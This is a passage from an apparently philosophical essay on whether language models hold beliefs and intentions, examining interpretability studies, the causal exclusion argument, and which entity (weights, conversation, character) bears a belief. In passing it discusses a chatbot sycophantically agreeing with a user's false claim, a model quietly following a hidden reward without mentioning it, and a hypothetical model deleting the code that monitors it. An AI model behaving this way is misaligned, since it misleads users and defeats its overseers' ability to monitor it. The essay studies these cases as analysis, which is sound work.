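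It is less clear how many models plan like this. Maar and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, added a vector to the activations at the end of the first line. This changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, even in models with only about a billion weights. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, instead used activation patching, which replaces activations from one run with those from another. In all three model families they tested, probes could detect the coming rhyme, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. These results may be compatible. Adding a strong enough vector shows that an experimenter can steer the network from a certain point, whereas patching tests whether the activations that normally occur there affect the output.

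### How much of an intention is this?

The philosopher Iwan Williams compares states like these with five marks of intention that he takes from Michael Bratman's work, as Friedman and Duede report:

- An intention has the function of bringing about what it represents.
- It can concern something some way off.
- It can be abstract, leaving open exactly how to carry it out.
- It involves commitment, so it resists reconsideration and has to fit with the agent's other intentions.
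- It plays a central part in planning.

Williams applies these marks to the rhyme states and to "function vectors". If a prompt lists pairs such as "hot, cold" and "tall, short", a model usually continues with opposites. Experimenters can extract a vector from the parts of the network that matter most to this task. Inserting it while the model processes an unrelated text makes the model produce opposites there too. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) suggests that such vectors may play part of the role of intentions in guiding action.

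Williams thinks that both kinds of state plausibly have the first three marks, but the evidence on abstraction is mixed. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions, although a person who intends to give the opposite of a word has the same intention in both formats. They also found other vectors that were more stable across formats. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* describes components whose combined output carries information about a model's *immediate* future actions, a much shorter time span than a plan for next week covers.

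Williams is most doubtful about commitment and planning, because the rejected rhyme continues to influence the line. Friedman and Duede's comparison with people who keep a plan B open is fair, but it does not show that the model has settled on plan A. Someone who buys a refundable ticket may have decided to travel or may still be undecided. An experimenter could test for the difference by making the chosen rhyme slightly less suitable halfway through the line. A committed model would keep the rhyme as long as it was workable, while an uncommitted one would switch as soon as another fit better.

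### A word put in the model's mouth

Jack Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models can tell what they intended to say. The model read a sentence and was asked to reply with the word that came to mind, but Lindsey filled in its reply with a random word, such as "bread". Asked afterwards whether it had meant to say this, the model typically called it an accident. When Lindsey repeated the exchange with an activation pattern for bread inserted before the point where the word appears, the model tended to accept "bread" as intentional and made up a reason why it had thought of bread.

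The pattern did not have a similar effect when inserted later, while the model was reading the question about whether it had meant the word. This suggests that the model answers partly from its earlier activations, rather than only working out afterwards whether "bread" was a likely reply. But those activations may have represented a prediction of what the model would say rather than an intention to say it.

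The experiment also shows that a model's explanation can refer to a real inner state and still be false. The model's answer implied that it had said "bread" because it meant to, but the word appeared only because the experimenter had inserted it. The model had a state that matched the word but didn't cause it, much as Davidson's driver may have had a reason to signal without acting on that reason.

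### From active concepts to attitudes

Finding that a concept is active is not enough to identify a belief or an intention. Chalmers imagines a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active. It could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, since a system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or have one as its goal. Chalmers calls the search for propositions and a system's attitudes to them "propositional interpretability". Its long-term aim is "thought logging", which means keeping a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes.

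An entry for the chatbot that agreed about Sydney might be "believes that Canberra is the capital; wants the user to be satisfied". A truth probe cannot produce such an entry, because it classifies only the statements that experimenters give it and at best detects belief, not desire.

Natural language autoencoders come closer, because they turn activations into ordinary sentences without anyone choosing a question in advance. To build one, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, started with two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first copy receives the activations for one token and writes a description of them. The second receives only this description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, which they measure as

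1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean).

This is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 if the descriptions are no help. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

They then used the descriptions to intervene on the carrot couplet in Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", reconstructed the activations from both versions, and added a scaled copy of the difference to the model's own activations. In one case, the model wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some attempts produced odd phrases such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". "Mouse" and "house" were about equally common, so the original activations may have represented several possible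 rhymes rather than one chosen word. Replacing the activations outright had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Another experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues comes closer to changing a belief. The instructions to Opus 4.6 contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and altered the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Adding a random vector had less effect. The edit reversed only the description of the reward, so it did not make a particular answer more likely simply by naming it. They take this as evidence that the description captured a belief that influenced the model's choice. But the model's preference for even numbers depended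 on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur when they used the model through its public interface.

The descriptions also include made-up details, because training rewards descriptions that help with reconstruction, whether or not they are true. In the couplet experiment, they referred to earlier text that did not exist, such as "Here is a verse that's short and sweet." Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this by comparing the descriptions with the text, but they had no similar way to check claims about what the model was thinking. The copy that writes the descriptions is itself a capable language model, so it might infer a plausible thought that was never in the activations.

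### The objection from varied behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that readings of a model's internal states cannot, on their own, show which mental state researchers have found. A state that tracks the truth, fits with other such states and guides the output could be a belief, but it could also be acceptance, like a lawyer's working assumption that her client is innocent. Or the model might have fragmented beliefs, with different ones active in different contexts. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to vary the stakes, the evidence and the setting and observe what the model does, which they don't do when they train a probe on a list of isolated sentences.

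They borrow an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish use an electric field to locate objects in the dark. Researchers had studied how the fish respond to electrical signals that covered their whole body. The researchers learned only by watching the fish catch prey that such signals are mainly communication from other fish, while signals from prey cover a small area. When they applied signals to a small area, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

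Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should start with behaviour and could largely set aside whether models have mental states. But their examples equally support combining behavioural tests with probes. Experimenters could read the same probe while changing the stakes in some conversations and the evidence in others. If the probe has found a belief, its readings should change with the evidence but not with the stakes. Behaviour alone also can't rule out rival possibilities, as Block's machine shows.

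### Looking inside the Sydney reply

On the inner-state reading, the three explanations of the Sydney reply make different claims about the network. If the chatbot made a sincere error, a state that had represented Canberra as the capital changed when the user insisted, which led to the new answer. If it was people-pleasing, that state stayed the same, and another state, representing the aim of pleasing the user, led it to say Sydney. If it merely produced likely text, the user's insistence led it to agree without any belief or aim.

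An experimenter could begin by applying a truth probe just before the chatbot answers "Sydney". If the probe now classified "the capital is Sydney" as true, this would fit sincere error. But the probe might be detecting how well a statement fits the conversation, and this one fits better once the user has made it. If the probe still classified Canberra as the capital, sincere error would be less likely, but the people-pleasing explanation would still need separate evidence that the chatbot aimed to please the user. Laubrock's pretrained models also gave answers that didn't match what they represented, and we don't need to suppose that they were trying to please anyone.

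Millière and Buckner describe a way to test whether a mistaken representation caused a mistaken output. Suppose a chatbot's activations represent Sydney as the capital of Australia. The experimenter changes only this representation, to Canberra, and has the chatbot answer again. If it now answers "Canberra", the mistaken representation probably caused the original answer. To test for people-pleasing, the experimenter would instead weaken the state that seems to represent the aim of pleasing the user, and the chatbot should then give the answer it represented as true. If the answer didn't change, the result would be hard to interpret, because the experimenter might have picked the wrong direction in the activations. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, intervening with the truth direction specific to sycophancy reduced the model's truthfulness, and by more than the general truth direction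 did.

If the experimenter has changed a belief about Australia, the change should also affect how the chatbot handles the tourist and the bet. If the chatbot answers "Canberra" but still sends the tourist to Sydney, the experimenter has probably only found a way to control one answer.

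## Whether mechanism leaves belief any causal work

On the purely mechanistic reading, weights, activations and circuits (groups of units that carry out a step of a computation) explain everything a chatbot writes, and talk of its beliefs adds nothing true. Worden (2026) takes a similar view in *AI and World Models*, arguing that only digital electronics happens inside a language model, that this is a "complete and accurate account" of the events in the computer, and that there are no beliefs inside it.

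The view is strongest when it also explains why so many people think otherwise. Worden points out that people instinctively attribute mental states to anything that can hold a conversation, and that models write phrases like "I believe" because these are common in their training data. Both would happen even if models had no beliefs, so neither is evidence that they have any.

Other critics of belief talk make weaker claims. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan accepts that "it knows" can be convenient shorthand, but warns that people who say this about a bare language model easily forget that the model's basic function is to predict likely words. Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng (2026) focus on how anthropomorphic assumptions hinder research on language models. Someone could accept both warnings and still think that models have some beliefs.

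Worden's premise also does not establish his conclusion. The water in a kettle can be hot even though a complete record of its molecules would not contain the word "temperature". To show that beliefs have no effects, a mechanist has to argue that the electronics leaves no causal role for them.

### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made an argument of this kind about people. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* explains, his target was the popular view that behaviour has both a sufficient physical cause and a distinct mental cause. When Jennie eats a peach, for example, the state of her brain is enough to make her do it, and on this view her mental state causes it too. Kim thought that an event could have two such causes only in unusual cases, as when two bullets hit a man at the same moment and either would have killed him.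 Applied to a language model, the argument is:

1. Computation fully causes each output.
2. What is fully caused has no further, distinct cause.
3. Beliefs are distinct from computations.

It follows that beliefs cause no outputs.

The first premise is hard to deny. The program picks tokens at random, but it computes the random numbers too, or gets them from some other physical process. But what happens can be described at several levels. The same network can run on different makes of chip, so its activations are not the same thing as any particular electronic process. If causes at lower levels rule out causes at higher ones, the electronics rules out activations and circuits as causes, and the physics of electrons rules out the electronics. A mechanist who wants to explain a reply by a circuit therefore needs a reason why circuits aren't ruled out, and the same reason might apply to beliefs.

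The identity reply rejects the third premise. Lightning is an electrical discharge, so it causes whatever the discharge causes. Similarly, if a chatbot's belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia is a pattern of activations, the belief causes whatever the pattern causes. But the same belief could be a different pattern in another model, or in the same model when the user writes in French. Each instance of the belief may still be an instance of some pattern, much as Davidson thought that each mental event in a person is a physical event. But then we can ask which of the pattern's properties mattered to what it caused. When a soprano shatters a glass, her words have a meaning, but the glass breaks because of their pitch and volume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* describes the modern problem as one about how mental properties could be relevant to what a body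 does.

### Causes that make a difference

The second premise depends on what it takes to be a cause. Stephen Yablo imagines a pigeon that pecks at anything red. It is shown a scarlet triangle, and it pecks. The scarlet color was enough to make it peck, but the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too, so it is better to say that it pecked because the triangle was red. Yablo concludes that a cause should be proportional to its effect, which means it should include what the effect needed and leave out the rest. The exact activations behind the word "Canberra" are like the scarlet, because they include many details that the answer did not need.

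According to James Woodward, one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. A mechanist may object that nobody can change a model's belief without changing its activations, so we can never test the belief on its own. Woodward thinks it is a mistake to demand that we hold fixed whatever a cause consists of. Nobody can heat a gas in a sealed tank without changing how its molecules move, but heating it still raises the pressure.

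Christian List and Peter Menzies say more precisely that a property makes a difference to an effect if the effect would occur when the property is present and would not occur when it is absent. Suppose that a thousand slightly different activation patterns all count as believing that Canberra is Australia's capital, and that a chatbot in any of them sends a tourist to Canberra to see the national parliament. Today the chatbot was in pattern 417. If it had not been in that pattern, it would probably have been in a very similar one and given the same answer, so pattern 417 did not make the difference. The belief did, because without it the chatbot would have sent the tourist elsewhere. But if two cities were almost tied and the smallest change in the activations would have changed the answer, the exact pattern made the difference.

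In *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, Weslake distinguishes two easily confused principles. Under the first, if a neural property is enough to cause some behaviour, no distinct mental property that depends on it also causes that behaviour. Under the second, a mental property and the neural property it depends on never both cause the same behaviour. A mechanist needs the first principle, because the second does not settle which of the two properties is the cause. In the tourist case, the second principle could just as well exclude pattern 417.

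List and Menzies deny that the exclusion principle holds for causes that make a difference. Jäger's *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* casts doubt on that denial by raising two objections to their account and developing an alternative from Yablo's work. But even if the principle holds, and at most one level can make the difference, mechanists still have to show that it is the lower one.

These replies defeat the claim that beliefs could never cause an output, but they don't show that any network contains a state that affects its outputs the way a belief would. There is also a separate argument that networks are the wrong kind of thing to contain such a state.

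### Whether one belief can act without the others

In 1990, the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that folk psychology requires beliefs to be separable. In their example, Alice can both send e-mail and speak to her research assistant at her office. She wants to do both, and either would be reason enough to go, but she may go for only one of those reasons. Explaining her trip by one reason rather than the other makes sense only if one belief can lead to an action while the other has no effect.

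Ramsey, Stich and Garon then trained a small network to classify sixteen simple sentences, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. The network stored all sixteen in the same weights, with none reserved for a single sentence. When they trained another network on the same sentences plus one more, its weights were different throughout. It seems senseless to ask which stored sentence was active when the network gave an answer. They concluded that if human minds work like this, people have no beliefs of the kind that folk psychology describes.

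Language models are networks, so the argument threatens the idea that a chatbot has beliefs that cause its outputs. Suppose a chatbot believes both that the user is a beginner and that its reply must stay under fifty words. If it stores all its beliefs in overlapping form, there may be no fact about which of these two led it to leave out the technical details.

Information can overlap in a network's units and still be separable. Suppose two units store two facts, *p* and *q*, as numbers. The first unit holds *p* + *q* and the second holds *p* − *q*, so each unit carries information about both facts. Adding the units gives 2*p*, and subtracting the second from the first gives 2*q*. An experimenter who raises both units by 1 increases *p* by 1 and leaves *q* unchanged. Each fact has its own direction in the network's activations, even though the two facts share the same units.

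*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network trained to classify whether two pairs of objects both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. A natural method is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results. Experimenters found no groups of units that held these two results, but they found both results after rotating the space of activations so that each new axis was a mixture of the old units.

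Larger models also provide some evidence of separability. Experimenters have changed a model's planned rhyme, or its judgment of whether a statement is true, by moving its activations along one direction. Millière and Buckner describe evidence that models can solve syllogisms with a circuit that ignores the subject matter, and that world knowledge encoded elsewhere in the network can override this circuit when the two conflict. If so, there can be a fact about which of the two determined the answer, which is the kind of fact Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought networks lacked.

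Other findings are less tidy. Millière and Buckner report that the network trained on Othello moves seems to combine many local rules, some of them conflicting, instead of following one consistent procedure. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols that store each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude. If a symbol appears twice, both occurrences lie along the same line, so no rotation can separate them.

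Ramsey, Stich and Garon were therefore too quick to infer that overlapping information cannot be separated. But they were right that anyone who claims one belief rather than another was the cause has to show that the first can change while the second stays the same.

### Swapping states between runs

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple account of a system correctly describes the causes in a more complicated one. Geiger and colleagues base their version on ideas about intervention like Woodward's. The simple account is a small diagram whose arrows show which variables affect which. It is accurate if changing a variable in the diagram has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

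The usual test of a simple account of a model is an interchange intervention. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, experimenters take an internal state that the model formed while processing one input and swap it in while the model processes another. They then check whether the model gives the answer it should give if the account is right. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines the score as the proportion of swaps in which the account and the model give the same output.

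For example, suppose we think that a certain state in a chatbot holds the capital of whichever country the user has mentioned. We ask for the first letter of Australia's capital and, while the chatbot is answering, replace that state with the one it formed when asked about Kenya. If we are right, it should answer "N", for Nairobi. But it should also answer "N" if the state holds the country rather than the capital. To tell which it holds, we can repeat the swap while asking which continent Australia is on. The answer should change to Africa if the state holds the country, but not if it holds the capital.

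We make 100 swaps, half with each kind of question, always using two countries on different continents whose capitals begin with different letters. For the letter questions, the answer changes to match the other country 46 times, stays the same 3 times and is something else once. For the continent questions, it stays the same 44 times, changes to match the other country 5 times and is something else once. The scores are:

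| What the state might hold | Letter questions | Continent questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital | 46 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 90% |
| The country | 46 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 51% |
| Nothing relevant | 3 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 47% |

The first account clearly scores best. But a score means little on its own, because an account on which the swaps have no effect still gets almost half the answers right (last row).

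If we add exceptions to the first account until it fits all 100 swaps, nothing the network does will ever count as a mistake. Geiger and colleagues point out that a state may be able to misrepresent something only if we prefer a simple account that fits slightly less well.

Causal abstraction offers another reply to the exclusion argument. The account in terms of the capital is a simplified version of the account in terms of activations, so both predict the same effect for each swap. They therefore don't describe rival causes of the same answer.

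### When every account fits

Before making any swaps, experimenters have to decide which changes in the network correspond to changes in the account. They usually train a mapping to find this correspondence, but if the mapping is flexible enough, the correspondence it finds can be meaningless. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem decades ago. They argued that almost any object runs almost any program if we may match the object's physical states to the program's steps however we like.

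Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem also affects causal abstraction. If there is no limit on the mapping, any algorithm fits any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- From every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
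- The network has room to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers.

The second and third conditions explain how this can happen. Because each input produces distinct activations, a mapping can identify the inputs that went into a swap, look up the answer the account requires, and supply activations that produce it. Like Block's lookup-table machine, it then gets the right results without using the process that is supposed to explain them.

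Their experiments show that such mappings can be learned in practice. In one task, the model must complete a sentence such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed account says that the model works out whether the giver was named first or second, then names the other person. With a flexible mapping, this account scored 100% even on untrained models, whose weights were random and which could not do the task by this method or any other.

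The scores became more informative when Sutter and colleagues restricted the mapping to rotations and similar linear operations. In a model with 410 million weights, the score then rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability, and was close to perfect only at the end. But it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even these simple mappings can learn some of the task themselves.

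A second safeguard is to test the mapping on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for testing than for training, the flexible mapping scored poorly. Geiger and colleagues think this is the key to the problem. They accept that a contrived mapping gives real control over the network, and even that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they deny that this explains much, because we nearly always want an explanation to apply to cases we have not yet seen. If a child really solves the task with two pairs by comparing within each pair, she should also succeed when we replace the faces with arrows. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in which internal variables found with linear mappings helped predict how models would handle variations on a task.

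Even linear mappings can support a false account. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the account that a model chooses between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject is male or female, so that it would write "the man is" but "the woman are". No competent model does this, but the researchers found a linear mapping under which swapping the subject's gender strongly shifted the verb. The mapping had joined two unrelated directions in the network, one that distinguished men from women and one that influenced the verb.

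Their other example is more worrying because the account is plausible. When a model adds 27 and 64, it might keep a record that it has to carry a one. If it does, replacing this record with the one from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. They found a mapping that made Llama 3.1 8B behave this way. When they deleted the two activation dimensions that the mapping used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The experimenters could control the answer by changing the state in those dimensions, but the model apparently did not need that state to add. This is strong evidence rather than proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

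An account that passes the swap test is more informative if the mapping is simple, works on new cases and fails on an untrained network, and if deleting the state damages the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

### Swapping states in the Sydney reply

The three explanations of the Sydney reply differ in whether the user's insistence affects the chatbot's belief about the capital, an aim of pleasing the user, or the answer directly. To test them with swaps, we first find the internal state that represents the capital, using conversations about other countries in which nobody disputes anything. Then, in the conversation about Australia, just before the chatbot gives in, we replace that state with the corresponding one from a conversation in which it still says Canberra. Only the sincere-error explanation, in which the insistence changed the chatbot's belief, predicts that the answer will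 change back to Canberra.

The other conversation should ideally be one in which the user insists just as firmly on a different mistake, such as one about the boiling point of water, and the chatbot still gives Canberra as the capital. If nobody was insisting on anything in that conversation, the swap might also bring in the information that the user is content, and the chatbot might then say Canberra only because the pressure has gone. We should also check that the chatbot can still report, after the swap, that the user said Sydney.

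If the answer changes back to Canberra in most of 100 such swaps, and the mapping passes the other checks, the likely-text explanation is doubtful, even though every step was computation. If the answer stays the same, we may have swapped the wrong state, or the chatbot may have been trying to please the user.

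## Which thing holds the belief

After the chatbot agreed that Sydney is the capital of Australia, whether it still believed that the capital is Canberra may depend on whether "it" refers to the weights or to the conversation. The weights had not changed and would still produce "Canberra" in a fresh conversation. But this conversation now included the user's objection, and the chatbot might have treated Sydney as the capital whenever the subject came up again. If so, the claim that the model believed it was Canberra could be true of the weights but not of the conversation.

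The bearer of a belief is the thing we attribute it to. For a language model, the main candidates are the trained weights, one running conversation, and the character the model plays, such as a helpful assistant or Charles Darwin.

### The weights

The weights store what the model learned in training, so it is natural to attribute to them the beliefs that show up in every conversation. If ten thousand users separately ask for the capital of Australia and all get "Canberra", it would be strange to explain this with ten thousand unrelated beliefs.

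The weights are a poor candidate for holding beliefs about anything the model learns from a user. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy, and the chatbot later leaves the almonds out of a cake recipe. "It believed she was allergic" is a good explanation, but the weights contain nothing about her. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports a similar point from Chalmers, that a model does not change during a conversation. He also objects that a model is an abstract mathematical function, which could exist without any computer running it, and that its behaviour varies too wildly between contexts to fit one set of beliefs. These two objections are less serious here, because we can talk about the running copies of a model instead of the abstract function, and a model that is inconsistent about politics may still be consistent about capital cities.

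The hardware is an even worse candidate. A company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip can work on many users' conversations at once.

### One running conversation

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation thread. This entity can believe that the user is allergic to nuts, and it remains the same entity when the computation moves from one machine to another.

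The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that nothing in a language model lasts long enough to hold a belief. The network runs separately for each token, and he thinks that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one run to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this overlooks the numbers the network stores for each token, which it can retrieve when it processes later ones. In Llama 3 70B, the run for the 101st token can draw on 64,000 links to earlier tokens, eight in each of 80 layers for each of the 100 tokens before it. When Claude planned to end a line with "rabbit", links like these carried the plan forward while it wrote the rest of the line.

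Companies sometimes switch a conversation to a different model partway through. Chalmers holds that the same entity continues, because the new model takes over the thread. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, because the new model can't use the old one's stored numbers and has to process the transcript again with its own weights. Their view is better suited to explaining particular outputs. If the old model planned to end a line with one word and the new model ends it with "habit" instead, the old model's plan can't explain that output.

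A conversation may also lack a belief that it seems to contain. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) discusses a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier answers. But if the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits them equally well. "It said yes because it was thinking of a cat" would then be false, since the chatbot had not settled on an object. A chatbot that wrote "cat" in hidden reasoning before the questions began could name a cat each time the reply was regenerated.

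### Five openings for the same patient

Smolin and Wilder showed that one hidden number predicts most of a strong model's decisions about a case. They also tested how much that number depends on the model's weights and how much on the conversation. They used two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and took 30 cases from each of three domains, one of which covered patients who might have kidney disease. For each case, each model wrote five separate openings in which it reasoned about the question without having to commit to a number. After each opening, they asked for a probability five times, which gave 750 answers per model in each domain.

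The weights and the patient's profile were the same each time, so any systematic difference between openings must come from what the model happened to write. Smolin and Wilder measured this as

share due to the opening = *B* / (*B* + *W*),

where *B* is the variance between openings and *W* is the variance among answers that follow the same opening. Suppose the average answer typically differs by 10 percentage points from one opening to another, and answers after a single opening also typically differ by 10 points. Then *B* and *W* are both 100, and the share is one half. This is roughly what they found.

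They also asked all sixteen questions after each opening and used some of the answers to predict the others. Answers given after a different opening for the same patient still helped, but those given after the same opening usually predicted better, sometimes much better.

These results support attributing some beliefs to the weights and others to the conversation. If a model gives a patient about a 70% chance of disease after three openings and 40% after the other two, "it thought the patient was probably ill" is true of three conversations and false of two. The weights have only a tendency to produce one view or the other. But the figure of one half leaves out differences between patients, so the weights may still explain why the model gives an old patient with diabetes a much higher chance of disease than a healthy young one. The answers also varied after the same opening, so the opening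 did not fully determine the model's view either.

### The character

Shanahan and colleagues think that neither the network nor the chatbot literally believes anything. They write that with a chatbot, "it is role-play all the way down". Suppose a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup says that France are the champions. On their account, the chatbot is playing a knowledgeable person from 2018, and that person holds the belief.

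People can distinguish an honest mistake from invention or deceit by regenerating a chatbot's reply. A chatbot making things up will give many different answers. One playing an honest but misinformed character will keep giving the same answer. One playing a deceptive character may also give one user the same answer repeatedly, but its answers should vary with what each user knows. For example, a dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age only to a buyer who doesn't already know it.

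Shanahan and colleagues described networks before post-training and were unsure how far their account applied afterwards. Marks and colleagues apply a similar idea to post-trained assistants and explain how a character's beliefs can affect the text. In one of their examples, Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job, and the network continues the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. To do this well, the network has to keep track of what each character knows and wants. Likewise, it has to keep track of what the Assistant believes in order to write the Assistant's replies.

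Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant's aims are the only ones involved. The network may be like a computer running a simulation, with no aims of its own. Or it may be like an actor who plays the Assistant for private reasons, in which case "it wanted to help" could be true of the character but false of the network.

Beckmann and Butlin suggest that some characters are stable enough to have minds, either within one conversation or across all the conversations in which a model plays them. They call these characters "personas", and give some evidence that a persona depends on more than the words in the transcript. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious, and shifted the stored numbers for its earlier replies back towards its usual assistant character, without changing any of the words. When they asked it ten times who it was, it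 called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original numbers and a "language model" every time with the altered ones.

If a persona has one mind across conversations, it can believe contradictory things, as when one user tells it that a bridge has closed and another tells it that the bridge is open. Beckmann and Butlin think this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. They may be right, but anyone explaining what the persona told the first user still has to specify which conversation they mean.

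### Does the network believe what the character says?

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compares what a model says in character with what truth probes read from its activations. The experimenters trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through an invisible "aether". They used the probes to score such claims on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. Training on 300 answers in character raised the score of the figures' false beliefs by only 0.05. When challenged, the model stood by these claims 14% of the time, and it often backed down while staying in character. More intensive character training raised the score by about 0.12, and the model then stood by the claims 62% of the time. Training a model on bad medical advice, which can make it malicious in general, had a larger effect,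 raising the score of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28.

A conversation can have a larger effect. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on simple questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then gave Gemma 3 27B a pre-written conversation, presented as its own, in which a chatbot praises the power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma's accuracy on questions about these claims fell from 78% to 0%, and the probe now classified the false answers as factual. Accuracy on general questions was still 95%. In a script where two chatbots argue about whether they are conscious, the probe's readings switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. The readings hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the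 sun.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret these changes as role play rather than changes of belief. That is right about the weights, which did not change, but the readings could still reflect what the character believes. They might also reflect no belief of either the weights or the character, because the experimenters supplied each answer before reading the activations and so could not tell whether the measured state would have produced that answer.

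The two studies used different models and probes, so it is hard to say why one found so much more change. Beckmann and Butlin's distinction between personas and shallower roles offers one possible reason. A model playing Darwin may still be the helpful assistant doing an impression, whereas one that calls itself a god may no longer be that assistant.

### A liar in a story

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a story about a burglar and a butler. The burglar demands to know where the jewels are. The butler knows they are in the study, but says, "In the bedroom." Whose belief explains this sentence?

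The butler's belief explains why he says "bedroom" rather than "study". We can test this by changing an earlier line so that he thinks the jewels are in the bedroom, then having the chatbot rewrite his reply. If he now sends the burglar somewhere else, his belief made a difference, at least in the sense that the network kept track of it. Someone who thinks characters have no real beliefs can accept this result but attribute the change to the network's record of the butler's mind.

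The story contains a lying butler because the Assistant believed that the user wanted one. If the user had asked for an honest butler, the sentence would have been different. The two explanations are compatible because they answer different questions. But the Assistant didn't lie, since it wasn't trying to convince the user that there are jewels in a bedroom. The weights contain a great deal of information about how liars talk, but none about these jewels.

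It is harder to tell who holds a belief when a character says something false about the real world. Marks and colleagues imagine a character who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have made the character wrong on purpose, or may have believed this too. With a chatbot, we can ask the Assistant outside the story what the boiling point of water is. If it says 100°C, the mistake was probably only the character's.

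### When parts of the network disagree

All this assumes that each bearer has one view at a time. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating why a model did something harmful, raises the objection, credited mostly to Jack Lindsey, that a model may be "split-brained". It may have a belief at one token but not at another, or one circuit may drive an action while another represents a negative judgement of it. The network may also influence the text in ways the Assistant is not aware of, so we can't safely infer the Assistant's character from everything it does.

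In a possible example from Marks and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model reasoned that the sum was correct, began its answer with "No", and then corrected itself. The researchers suspect that the network was combining two versions of the Assistant, one that answers "no" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions and one that knows the answer. Explaining the "No" by saying that the chatbot believed the sum was wrong ignores the reasoning it had just written.

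The problem is more serious when we want to assign blame. Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors it, while a circuit that has no influence on the deletion represents it as wrong. It would be misleading to say "It knew this was wrong and did it anyway", because that suggests the model took the judgement into account and overrode it. An experimenter could check whether the judgement affects the model's behavior by strengthening it and seeing whether deletions become rarer.

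The post defines a motivation as a simple factor that helps explain what a model does across many contexts, regardless of how the model works internally. This definition is reasonable for predicting what the model will do next. It is less helpful for deciding whether the model knew that a particular deletion was wrong, because a model can behave predictably even if its judgement and its action are unrelated.

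### Name the bearer before scoring

Before we score an explanation, then, we should say which bearer it is about and, if the bearer's view may change, at what point in the text. Different bearers call for different tests:

| Who or what believed it was Canberra? | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The weights | Ask in many fresh conversations, with the model playing different characters |
| The conversation, just after the objection | Continue it many times from that point, and see which city the replies treat as the capital |
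| The Assistant | Compare what it says as itself with what it writes for other characters in the same conversation |

The belief and the desire in an explanation also have to belong to the same thing. If Alice believes there is beer in the fridge and Bob wants one, this does not explain why either of them would walk to the fridge. Someone who says that a chatbot answered "Sydney" because it knew Australia's capital was Canberra but wanted to please the user may be making the same mistake. Their evidence for the belief may come from fresh conversations, and so be about the weights, while the desire to please belongs to the Assistant in this conversation. They still need to show that the Assistant believed the capital was Canberra when it said Sydney.

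## Testing an explanation by changing what the model believes

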